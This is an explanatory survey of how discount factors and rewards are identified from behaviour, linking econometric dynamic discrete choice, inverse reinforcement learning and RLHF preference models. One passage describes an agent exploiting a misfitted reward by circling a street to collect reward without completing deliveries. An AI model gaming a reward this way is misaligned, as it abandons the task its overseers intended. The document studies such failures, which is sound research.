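Many people finish a tax return or pay a fine just before the deadline, which looks like procrastination. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of a job that takes longer each day it is put off, the analyst knew how much work the job would take on each day and could draw conclusions about β. Usually the analyst observes only the time at which the agent finishes the task. Heidhues and Strack (2019) prove in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* that the analyst can infer nothing from this time about β, δ, or whether the agent is sophisticated or fully naive.

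The problem is that an agent with no present bias also has a reason to wait, since tomorrow may be a better day for the task. Suppose the agent has five days, and doing the task is worth a random amount each day between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. If it waits until the last day, it must do the task then, for an expected value of 0. On the fourth day it therefore does the task whenever that day's value is above 0, which happens half the time. Having that choice on the fourth day is worth 0.25 on average, so on the third day the agent acts only if the value is above 0.25, which happens 37.5% of the time. The agent becomes more likely to act as the deadline approaches, even though it has no present bias.

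Heidhues and Strack imagine an analyst who knows the exact probability of completion on each day, the mean and variance of the daily values, and that δ is 1, but assumes the wrong shape for the values' distribution. The true β is 1, but the analyst estimates it at about 0.82 when assuming a normal distribution and about 0.57 when assuming an extreme value distribution. More generally, for any β and δ, and any pattern in which completion becomes no less likely as the deadline approaches, some distribution of daily values fits the pattern exactly.

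The analyst can learn more by asking what the agent would pay each day to keep the option of doing the task later. As fewer days remain, this amount falls sharply for an agent that hopes for a better day and more slowly for a present-biased agent. In the same example, the analyst learns almost nothing about β from five days of answers, but can narrow it down well from 20 days if δ is already known.

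### Changing a plan

Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that people with no present bias could also reverse their choices, although reversals seem to be more direct evidence of present bias. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, for example, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% did so when they could choose again on the day.

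Suppose that, on the day, a person has an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility and a 20% chance of feeling so full that they prefer the healthy one by 5 units. A week ahead, the expected utility of the unhealthy snack relative to the healthy one is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so they order the healthy one. On the day, they switch to the unhealthy one 80% of the time. Switches in only one direction therefore aren't enough to show present bias if the person learns about their own tastes after ordering.

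Strack and Taubinsky prove that, under fairly general conditions, reversals rule out time-consistent preferences only if the agent prefers one option in advance and is certain to prefer the other later. Real data rarely show this pattern. They also consider an agent that plans to do half of some work on each of two dates but, on average, does only 45% of it on the first. With the same disutility of effort, the estimate of β can be 0.15 or 8.17, depending on what the analyst assumes about how the work's difficulty on one date relates to its difficulty on the other.

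An analyst can measure β if the agent learns nothing new about the value of some reward, such as money paid far in the future. Suppose the analyst asks the agent, both in advance and on the day of a task, what smallest payment of this kind it would accept for doing the task. Without present bias, the average answer on the day should equal the answer in advance. If β is 0.8, it should be 25% higher, because on the day the agent discounts the money by β but not the effort.

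*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* suggests another approach, which is to look for agents that pay to restrict their own future choices. But Strack and Taubinsky find that combining data on choice reversals with data on who accepts such commitments doesn't solve the identification problem.

### Same fit, different predictions

If every discount factor fits the record equally well, it may seem harmless to choose a convenient one. The previous section showed that even a static analyst predicts the response to a one-month price cut correctly. The errors are much larger when a policy moves money through time. Suppose the owner in the two-state example receives a one-time promise of 1 unit, payable next month, for replacing the engine now. The promise raises the log odds of replacement by δ:

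| Discount factor the analyst assumes | Replacement cost that fits the record | Predicted replacement rate for old engines, with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 42% |

All three analysts fit the original record perfectly, but only the one who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 predicts correctly. For the same reason, the estimated saving from upfront solar subsidies depends on the discount factor.

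Even an analyst who knows δ can make wrong predictions by normalising the wrong utility. The analyst can infer only differences in utility from choices, and so has to fix the utility of one action in every state. In the engine example, this means assuming that a replacement costs the same whichever engine the agent removes. But the agent might sell the engine it removes, and get 1 unit more for a new one than for an old one. With a δ of 0.9, the observed replacement rates would then imply that replacing a new engine costs 3.9, replacing an old one costs 4.9, and running an old one costs 2. These costs fit the record exactly as well as the original costs of 3 and 1.

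The two accounts also predict the same response to any fixed reduction in the replacement price, whether temporary or permanent. Their predictions differ if engines become more durable. Suppose a new engine, if kept, now has a 50% chance of still being as good as new next month. The original account predicts that the agent will replace old engines in 31% of months, and the account with resale values predicts 41%. The analyst could use data on resale prices to choose between the two accounts. Hao and colleagues show that assumptions about the shape of utility can sometimes replace the normalisation. They also show that these assumptions can sometimes identify the discount factor without identifying the utilities, in which case predictions that depend on the utilities would still be uncertain.

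## The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to maximise the discounted total of these rewards. Chess has an obvious reward, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but it's hard to say what reward would teach a robot to scramble an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this field with the econometrics that Rust began with Zuercher's engines, and finds that the two developed separately but arrived at nearly the same equations.

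Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that always takes the best action. Suppose the reward depends only on the agent's state, and write x for today's state, x′ for tomorrow's and V for the value of a state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives Ng and Russell's condition for an action a* to be optimal:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')\mid x,a^*]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[V(x')\mid x,a]\quad\text{for every other action }a$$

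Today's reward is the same for every action, so it cancels and the choice depends only on future rewards. In the daily offer of $3 or a coin flip, the future rewards cancelled instead.

A reward of zero in every state satisfies this condition for any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Ziebart and colleagues later objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, so they shouldn't have to outperform every alternative.

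Ziebart and colleagues' own method starts from features, such as a taxi route's distance and types of road. The analyst adds up the features in the demonstrations and considers all the ways of behaving that would produce the same totals on average. The analyst then picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how random the choices are, to avoid assuming anything the data don't require. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features. If the demonstrators collect more of a feature than the model predicts, the analyst raises its weight. In a test on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had set aside.

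The first version, from 2008, also counted randomness in the environment as entropy. Rawat and Rust note that this makes the modelled agent risk-seeking when outcomes are uncertain. An analyst using this version would therefore have to infer lower rewards for risky actions to fit the same choices. The 2010 version counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

### Two derivations of one formula

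Write R(x, a) for the reward from action a in state x, and v(x, a) for the action's total value:

$$v(x,a)=R(x,a)+\delta\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')\mid x,a]$$

In the maximum-entropy model, the agent chooses a probability P(a) for each action and receives a bonus for entropy:

$$V(x)=\max_P\ \sum_a P(a)\big[v(x,a)-\ln P(a)\big]$$

At the best probabilities, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This requires the bracket to be the same for every action. The bracket's average is V(x), so each bracket must equal V(x), and therefore P(a) = e^{v(x,a) − V(x)}. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

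$$V(x)=\ln\sum_a e^{v(x,a)}\qquad\quad P(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{v(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(x,b)}}$$

Rust's model has the same formulas, but in it mean-zero logit shocks replace the bonus, and V(x) is the expected value of the best action, including its shock.

| | Logit dynamic discrete choice | Maximum-entropy model |
|---|---|---|
| R(x, a) | current utility | reward |
| v(x, a) | choice-specific value | soft Q-value |
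| V(x) | expected surplus, before the agent sees the shocks | soft value |
| P(a given x) | conditional choice probability | policy |
| Source of randomness | shocks that only the agent sees | a bonus for entropy |

The earlier calculation for the two-state engine therefore applies to both models. The owner replaces the engine in 9.6% of the months when it is new and 22.5% of the months when it is old. In the maximum-entropy model, the bonus is worth 0.32 in a month with a new engine and 0.53 in a month with an old one. In Rust's model, the owner gains the same amounts on average by choosing actions with favourable shocks.

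The interpretations still differ. Rust's agent never randomises, and its choices look random only to an analyst who can't see the shocks. The maximum-entropy agent knows no more than the analyst and randomises because it values entropy. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people should value entropy, though some of Agranov and Ortoleva's students did mix their answers on purpose. An analyst can't tell from choice frequencies alone which interpretation is right.

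Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, uses the same formula for P but treats randomness as error. The agent makes mistakes but values each action as if it will make no more of them. An owner who plans without errors or shocks would never replace an engine at these costs, so having a new one is worth a full month's running cost, 1 instead of 0.85. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality would therefore infer a replacement cost of 2.24 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.14, when the true cost is 3.

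### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that an analyst can change a reward substantially without changing the best behaviour. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and add δΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward whenever the agent moves from x to x′. Over a whole sequence of states, the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t\big[\delta\,\Phi(x_{t+1})-\Phi(x_t)\big]=-\Phi(x_0)$$

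Only the starting state's potential remains, and no choice can change that. This is called potential shaping.

The earlier example of an owner who sells the old engine is a case of potential shaping. Start from the original costs, with δ = 0.9, and give a new engine a potential of 9 and an old one a potential of 10. The rewards then become:

- keeping a new engine: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- keeping an old engine: −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −2
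- replacing a new engine: −3 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −3.9
- replacing an old engine: −3 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −4.9

These are the costs in the account with resale values, which fitted the record equally well.

A potential has one free number per state. Economists remove the same freedom by fixing the reward of a reference action, which machine-learning researchers call an anchor action. Any anchor reward works if the analyst only wants some reward that explains the behaviour, but the choice matters for predictions about a new environment, as the resale account showed.

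Rawat and Rust point out that one reward, the logarithm of the choice probability, reproduces any observed behaviour perfectly. An agent with this reward values every state equally, so its choices don't depend on which states they lead to. If engines became more durable but still had a 50% chance of staying new for another month, an analyst using this reward would wrongly predict no change in behaviour.

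Ng, Harada and Russell's addition depends on the state that follows, so it leaves choices unchanged in any environment. But analysts usually record a single reward for each state and action, averaged over the states that followed in the original environment. In the resale account, keeping a new engine had a reward of 0 because the engine was certain to be old next month. With durable engines, the same potential would make that reward 0.9 × 9.5 − 9 = −0.45. An analyst who still uses 0 will therefore overestimate how often the owner replaces old engines.

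Fu and colleagues try to avoid this by learning the reward and the potential separately, with one neural network for each. In one test, they disabled two legs of simulated four-legged robots after training. The robot trained by imitation failed completely, while the one that used the separated reward learned a new way to crawl. However, their proof that the method recovers the true reward requires deterministic transitions and a reward that doesn't depend on the action, so it doesn't cover a reward that includes a replacement cost.

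### A second discount factor or a second environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy. The analyst may assign any value V(x) to each state, and exactly one reward then produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

$$R(x,a)=\ln P(a\mid x)+V(x)-\delta\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')\mid x,a]$$

Suppose the analyst also observes a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or environment, and marks everything about that agent with a tilde. Both agents' formulas must give the same R, so subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

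$$\ln\frac{P(a\mid x)}{\tilde P(a\mid x)}=\big[\tilde V(x)-\tilde\delta\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde V(x')\mid x,a]\big]-\big[V(x)-\delta\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')\mid x,a]\big]$$

The analyst knows everything here except the values of the states. Each state-action pair gives one linear equation, and each state has two unknowns. If the equations determine either agent's values up to a constant, the formula for R gives the reward up to a constant, and this constant has no effect on behaviour.

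Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if the equations are informative enough for this. To check, the analyst looks for two functions w and w̃ that satisfy

$$w(x)-\delta\,\mathbb{E}[w(x')\mid x,a]=\tilde w(x)-\tilde\delta\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(x')\mid x,a]$$

in every state and for every action. The pair is value-distinguishing if, in every solution, at least one of the functions is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the same idea through shaping. The analyst can't identify the reward if one potential in the first problem and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way.

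Take two engine owners with the same costs, one with a δ of 0.9 and the other with a δ of 0.5. The less patient owner replaces 7.2% of new engines and 17.4% of old ones. Write D and D̃ for how much more a new engine is worth than an old one to the patient and the impatient owner. Their probabilities of keeping each engine and their log odds of replacing a new one give

$$D-\tilde D=-0.037\qquad\qquad 0.9\,D-0.5\,\tilde D=0.320$$

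The solution is D = 0.85 and D̃ = 0.88, which gives a running cost of 1 and a replacement cost of 3, for new and old engines alike. With only one owner, an analyst had to assume that new and old engines cost the same to replace. Here the equal cost follows from the data, and the resale account no longer fits.

The discount factors have to be far apart. If they were 0.9 and 0.85, an error of 0.01 in the second equation would change D by 0.2. Cao and colleagues used 0.95 and 0.25 in a simulation with ten states and five actions. They first ran the estimation from six random starting points, using only the patient agent's policy. Each run matched the agent's behaviour but produced the wrong rewards. When they added the second policy, they recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

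A second environment works in the same way. Observing one owner with ordinary engines and then with durable ones would distinguish the true costs from the resale account, because the two predict replacement rates of 31% and 41%. Lu and Saito's analyst does something close to this by changing tomorrow's menu while leaving today's consumption alone. An exclusion restriction relies on a similar change that happens to occur within a single record.

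Cao and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the discount factors. In the engine example, a second environment can also reveal δ, provided δ is the same in both environments. The log odds show that the prospect of a new engine next month is worth 0.76 today with ordinary engines and 1.18 with durable ones. If δ were 0.5, these figures would imply that an old engine costs 1.68 more a month to run than a new one in the first environment, but 2.05 more in the second. The two estimates agree only when δ is 0.9.

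The analyst would learn less from two owners whose discount factors were unknown. Owners with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and a replacement cost of 3 behave exactly like owners with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.12 and a replacement cost of 2.66. Rawat and Rust credit Yao and colleagues (2024) with showing that an analyst can infer both the reward and the discount factors from the behavior of experts with different planning horizons. This can't be true of every environment, because it fails in the engine example.

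An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour in new environments may not need to identify the reward fully. According to Rawat and Rust, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a reward learned in several environments will transfer to new ones if the environments' transition probabilities are linearly independent. They add that linear independence isn't enough when data is limited, because the error also depends on how different the environments are.

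### When the assumed discounting is wrong

A reward inferred with the wrong discount factor still fits the recorded choices, so it causes errors only when someone combines it with a more accurate discount factor. Suppose an analyst assumes a δ of 0 and infers a replacement cost of 2.24, and an engineer then trains a machine on the inferred costs with the owner's true δ of 0.9. The machine replaces 36% of old engines, while the owner replaces 22.5%. The low inferred cost already includes the future benefits of a new engine, so the machine counts them twice.

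If an agent doesn't discount exponentially, knowing exactly how it discounts may not be enough to infer what is best for it. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, in general, the behaviour of such agents doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that is best for them. These include agents that discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1 + kt).

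Their example of a hyperbolic discounter is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person wants to join and exercise. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting can't explain this with the true rewards, because going home without joining would have saved the price of the membership. The analyst would have to conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships. A sophisticated person doesn't join at all, and one who could commit to the plan would join and exercise. Skalse and Abate therefore define a model of behaviour for each of these three types of agent.

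The same gym illustrates the main result. Suppose the person chooses with logit noise and is sophisticated, so they take into account how often they will actually exercise. With the rewards above, they join 39% of the time and, once joined, exercise 27% of the time. If the rewards change to −0.55 for buying, −6 for exercising and 10 for the results, both percentages stay the same. But the whole plan is now worth −0.55 − 6/2 + 10/3 = −0.22 at the start, so the person would rather stay at home than commit to exercising. An analyst who knows the discount function and has unlimited data therefore still can't tell whether this person would welcome a commitment to exercise.

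With exponential discounting, this couldn't happen. Exercising and its results would have the same relative weights at the start as at the gym, so the analyst could work out the value of the whole plan from the two choices.

### Estimators for both fields

Because the equations match, a method built for one field also works in the other. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) presents a method designed for records with more possible states than Rust's algorithm can handle. The method doesn't require the analyst to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state.

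The method, called GLADIUS, trains a neural network to estimate the total value v(x, a) of every action. The network's choice probabilities must fit the observed choices, but this determines only the differences in value between actions in the same state. The estimated values must also satisfy the Bellman equation for the anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows, and this fixes the level of the values in each state.

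The second goal is harder because the record shows only one next state for each choice. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 3 with equal probability, and ignore discounting and the immediate reward. The action is worth 2, but a network that predicts 2 is off by 1 every time. Minimising the squared error alone would penalise the network for randomness in the environment, and it could learn the wrong values. Kang and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the average value of the next state. They subtract its squared error from the first network's. The reward of each action is then its total value minus the second network's discounted prediction.

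Kang and colleagues prove that the method's estimates converge to the true values, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. The proof assumes that the analyst knows δ and the anchor rewards, that the agent follows the logit model, and that the network can represent the true values.

They tested it on simulated buses with a running cost of 1 per unit of mileage, a replacement cost of 5 and a δ of 0.95. The table shows the average percentage error in the estimated rewards, from records of 100 periods per bus:

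| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses |
|---|---|---|
| GLADIUS | 3.44% | 0.52% |
| Rust's algorithm, given the true transition probabilities and the linear form of the costs | 3.62% | 0.71% |
| SAmQ, which groups similar states together | 4.92% | 1.55% |
| Behavioural cloning, which only copies the choices | 80.55% | 72.17% |
| IQ-Learn, which matches how often each state and action occur | 114.13% | 112.98% |

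GLADIUS scores slightly better than Rust's algorithm, even though Rust's algorithm had extra information. But the score gives most weight to the states that occur most often, and nearly all the observations are at mileages from 1 to 5. At a mileage of 10, which never occurs in the data, the true running cost is 10, while GLADIUS estimates 9.36 and Rust's algorithm estimates 10.12. An analyst who wants to know what would happen if engines ran for longer would be better off with Rust's algorithm, as long as costs are linear.

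The advantage of GLADIUS is clearer when there are many states. Kang and colleagues added 100 irrelevant variables to each bus, without labeling them as irrelevant, and the error with 1,000 buses rose to only about 11%. Rust's algorithm can't handle a problem of that size.

If the environment won't change, the analyst may not need a reward. Kang and colleagues argue that behavioural cloning should beat their method, GLADIUS, when the aim is only to imitate. On a simulated Moon landing, GLADIUS did better after one demonstration (107% of the expert's average score, against 103% for cloning) but worse after seven (101% against 106%).

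*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) relaxes the anchor assumption by letting the analyst know a weighted combination of the rewards in each state instead of the reward of one action. Its method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier one that used anchor actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how to measure the uncertainty of estimates such as the expected return under a different policy, without requiring a simple formula for the reward. It also needs a restriction such as a fixed reward for a reference action.

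Sometimes the anchor is easy to justify. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any point. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the story, so the researchers could set both the reward for stopping and the value of everything after it to zero. An engine owner can't stop in this way, because replacing an engine always leads to another month with another engine.

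## Learning human values from behaviour

Many AI systems learn from people's comparisons instead of their demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two short clips of an agent's behaviour, or two replies from a chatbot, and picks the better one. A program fits a reward function to many of these choices, and the agent then learns to maximise it. The usual program applies the logit rule and calculates a clip's value as the sum of the rewards in it. This leaves out whatever follows the clip, which is the same mistake the static analyst makes.

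In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare clips of two cars. One car is speeding towards a brick wall when its clip ends. The other avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the scrape is penalised within the clips, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones.

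### Regret and the advantage function

As before, v(x, a) is the total value of action a in state x, including everything that follows. V(x) is now the total value of the best action there. The advantage function is the difference:

$$A(x,a)=v(x,a)-V(x)$$

The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed.

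Suppose a delivery van is three streets from its destination, each street costs 1, and there is no discounting. Driving one street closer costs 1 and saves 1 later, so its advantage is 0. Driving one street away costs 1 and adds 1 to the remaining trip, so its advantage is −2. Here are two clips of two steps each:

| Clip | Summed reward | Summed advantage | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination twice | −2 | 0 | 0 |
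| Away from the destination twice | −2 | −4 | 4 |

Under the summed-reward model, people would pick each clip half the time. Under the regret model, the log odds of picking the first clip are 4, so they would pick it 98% of the time.

Both models set the log odds equal to the difference between two sums of per-step numbers, and the program searches for the numbers that fit. If people judge by regret, the program finds 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away, and labels these numbers rewards, although the true reward is −1 for both steps. Anyone who read them as rewards would wrongly conclude that a person who dislikes long trips dislikes driving in one direction.

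Even the advantages of single steps may remain uncertain. *PAWS* (2026) points out that many different per-step advantages give the same total for a clip. A two-step total of −4, for example, could be −2 and −2, or −4 and 0. The paper's method therefore applies the fitted function only to whole clips when training the agent.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 50 people, who first learned a delivery game with known rewards and then made 1,812 comparisons between clips. The regret model gave people's choices a geometric mean probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing, so neither model predicted individual choices well. More direct evidence that people took the future into account comes from pairs of clips whose summed rewards differed by the same small amount. Among these pairs, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's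 prospects more.

With about 180 comparisons or more, the regret model and the summed-reward model both always learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often. Knox and colleagues had even collected some of the comparisons only to help the summed-reward model. Without them, that model did worse than random driving.

### When the mistake does no harm

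If people judge by regret, it's puzzling that systems built on summed reward work so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards can earn a total of at most zero, which it gets by always taking the best action. Its discount factor makes no difference, because the best possible future is worth zero from every state.

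The static costs in the engine example lack this property, so a machine that used them with a δ of 0.9 counted the future twice.

Chatbots may benefit from the same luck. The developers of ChatGPT and similar systems fitted a reward to single replies, then trained the model as if nothing followed each reply, which sets δ to 0. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify for multi-turn conversations. But if the people comparing replies considered where the conversation was heading, the fitted reward is actually an advantage, which already accounts for later turns.

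However, the fit doesn't guarantee a maximum of zero. Adding the same number to every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing the clips can't detect the added number. If the fit adds 1.5, a step towards the destination earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. The van can then drive back and forth along the same street, earning 1 per round trip, without ever delivering anything. It would still deliver if it took the action with the highest fitted number at each step.

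Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the fitted numbers in 1,080 simulated runs, and performance differed in only 75. In 73 of those, they could predict which way would do better from whether the agent could gain reward by going round in circles and whether the best behaviour was to finish the task. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of zero, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

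Treating advantages as rewards can fail when the environment changes, even if the advantages are exact. Suppose the van is five streets away when a new bridge opens, so that driving away twice now brings it to the destination. The true rewards total −2 by the bridge and −5 by the old route. The old advantages total −4 by the bridge and 0 by the old route, so a van that treats them as rewards takes the old route.

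Summed reward is still used, for instance in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes both models as mainstream. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete runs instead of clips, so the comparison leaves out nothing that happens later. The two models agree if both runs start in the same state, finish the task and involve no chance.

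### What people expect the agent to do next

The regret model assumes that people know the best continuation. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires them to understand how the whole environment works, and proposes an intermediate model. People may also doubt that the agent will continue well. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one.

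Their model replaces the best continuation with the one the person expects. Suppose a risky move leads to a fork where the agent wins or loses 10, and a safe move is worth 0. Someone who expects the agent to choose correctly 90% of the time values the risky move at 8 and recommends it. If the trained agent chooses correctly only 40% of the time, the move is worth −2. Dandekar and colleagues found that influencing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities could change their comparisons. In simulations, the trained agent usually did best when those beliefs were realistic, which often meant not assuming perfect play.

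*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge an unfinished piece of behaviour by imagining how it might plausibly continue, while current RLHF for language models treats the judgement as being about the piece alone.

Another approach is to change how people judge, so that their choices fit the program's model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed each clip's regret to 43 people and its summed reward to 39 others. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but both groups' choices moved towards the model behind the number they saw. Teaching people to calculate one of the numbers also worked, at least within the same game. In a new game, people trained on summed reward still followed it, but training on regret had no detectable effect. Hatgis-Kessell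 and colleagues suspect this is because regret is tiring to calculate. The same person with the same values can give different comparisons depending on how the experimenter sets up the task, so the right model depends partly on that setup.

### Why behaviour can't separate planning from values

Regret, summed reward and expected continuation are different accounts of how a person gets from values to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never show which account is right. They use "planner" for everything that turns a reward into behaviour, including foresight, biases and mistakes. Their argument runs as follows:

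1. Behaviour is the output of a planner applied to a reward, and the analyst sees only the output.
2. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour that the analyst observed.
3. More data won't help, because an analyst who already knew what the person would do in every situation would face the same choice of explanations.
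4. Preferring simple explanations won't help either. Every planner and reward together determine the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as that. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that considers only the present with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
5. Reversing both parts of a pair leaves the behaviour unchanged. A person who pursues their values competently looks exactly like one who has the opposite values and always does the worst thing by them. The two explanations are almost equally simple.
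6. The explanation we would accept is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The analyst therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasonable planning, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The planner that considers only the present is a static agent, so the static analyst's interpretation is one of the absurd pairs. The earlier result that every discount factor fits a record of choices is a milder case of the same problem, since only one part of the planner is unknown.

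Simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the true pair is the shortest, but they argue that any reasonable language can express the absurd pairs briefly. The sixth step is weaker. They call it a conjecture and support it mainly with evidence that people disagree, with each other and with themselves, about what is rational.

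People work out each other's wishes all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. An analyst could try to build in the same assumptions. Assuming noisy rationality is too strong, since it rules out systematic bias, but many weaker assumptions are possible. Some researchers have started from a noisily rational planner and let a program adjust it to fit the data. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the researchers who tried to learn biases in this general way concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge.

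Evidence beyond choices can also help. A smoker may say they wish they could quit, and response times may show how strongly someone prefers an option. But the analyst must still assume that the smoker is sincere, or that fast answers mean strong preferences. These assumptions are often reasonable, and they rule out the absurd pairs, but they are still assumptions about how people's minds work. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

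### Inferring preferences from biased planners

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already shown how an analyst can infer preferences by considering a limited set of possible planners. Their agents may have false beliefs and may discount hyperbolically. Those who discount hyperbolically may be naive or sophisticated about it. The analyst starts with a probability for each combination of tastes, beliefs and biases, then updates these probabilities after seeing what the agent does.

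In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Suppose a donut is worth 8 at once and −6 one step later, the café meal is worth 3 at once and 6 one step later, and a payoff d steps away has weight 1/(1 + d). When the shop is three steps away and the café five, the donut is worth 8/4 − 6/5 = 0.8 and the meal 3/6 + 6/7 ≈ 1.36, so Alice heads for the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth 8 − 6/2 = 5 and the meal 3/3 + 6/4 = 2.5, so she goes in. Alice is naive and didn't predict that her preference would change. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she predicts the change and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

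Evans and colleagues then considered an agent who ate at a donut shop on two trips and took Beth's detour to the café on a third. Under a model with only random noise, the agent appears to prefer donuts and the third trip looks like an accident. Their model gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, because the detour makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% (margin of error 7 points) also thought the agent preferred the café.

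Both figures are close to even odds, so three trips provide little evidence. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the model's assumptions match theirs. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

### How much a wrong model matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, and Hong and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions in a continuous range, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's in every situation but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data.

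They also prove a more hopeful result. Write θ for the numbers that define the reward, θ* for their true values and θ̃ for the analyst's estimates. Let D be the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions under the true reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\big\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

The constant c is larger when the fit worsens faster as θ moves away from its best value. The proof requires the probability of each action to respond to θ in a well-behaved way. For example, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further.

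For a wrong discount factor, with n actions and rewards no larger than R in size, they show that

$$D\ \le\ \frac{2nR}{(1-\tilde\delta)(1-\delta^*)}\,\big|\tilde\delta-\delta^*\big|$$

This limit can be very loose. In the two-state engine example, with a true δ of 0.9 and an assumed δ of 0.5, the limit is 96, while the actual divergence is below 0.01.

Hong and colleagues then tested the relationship in simulations and with 10 people playing a Moon-landing game. The closer the model came to the players' real behaviour, the better the estimate of where they were trying to land. This was an easy case because only one number was unknown.

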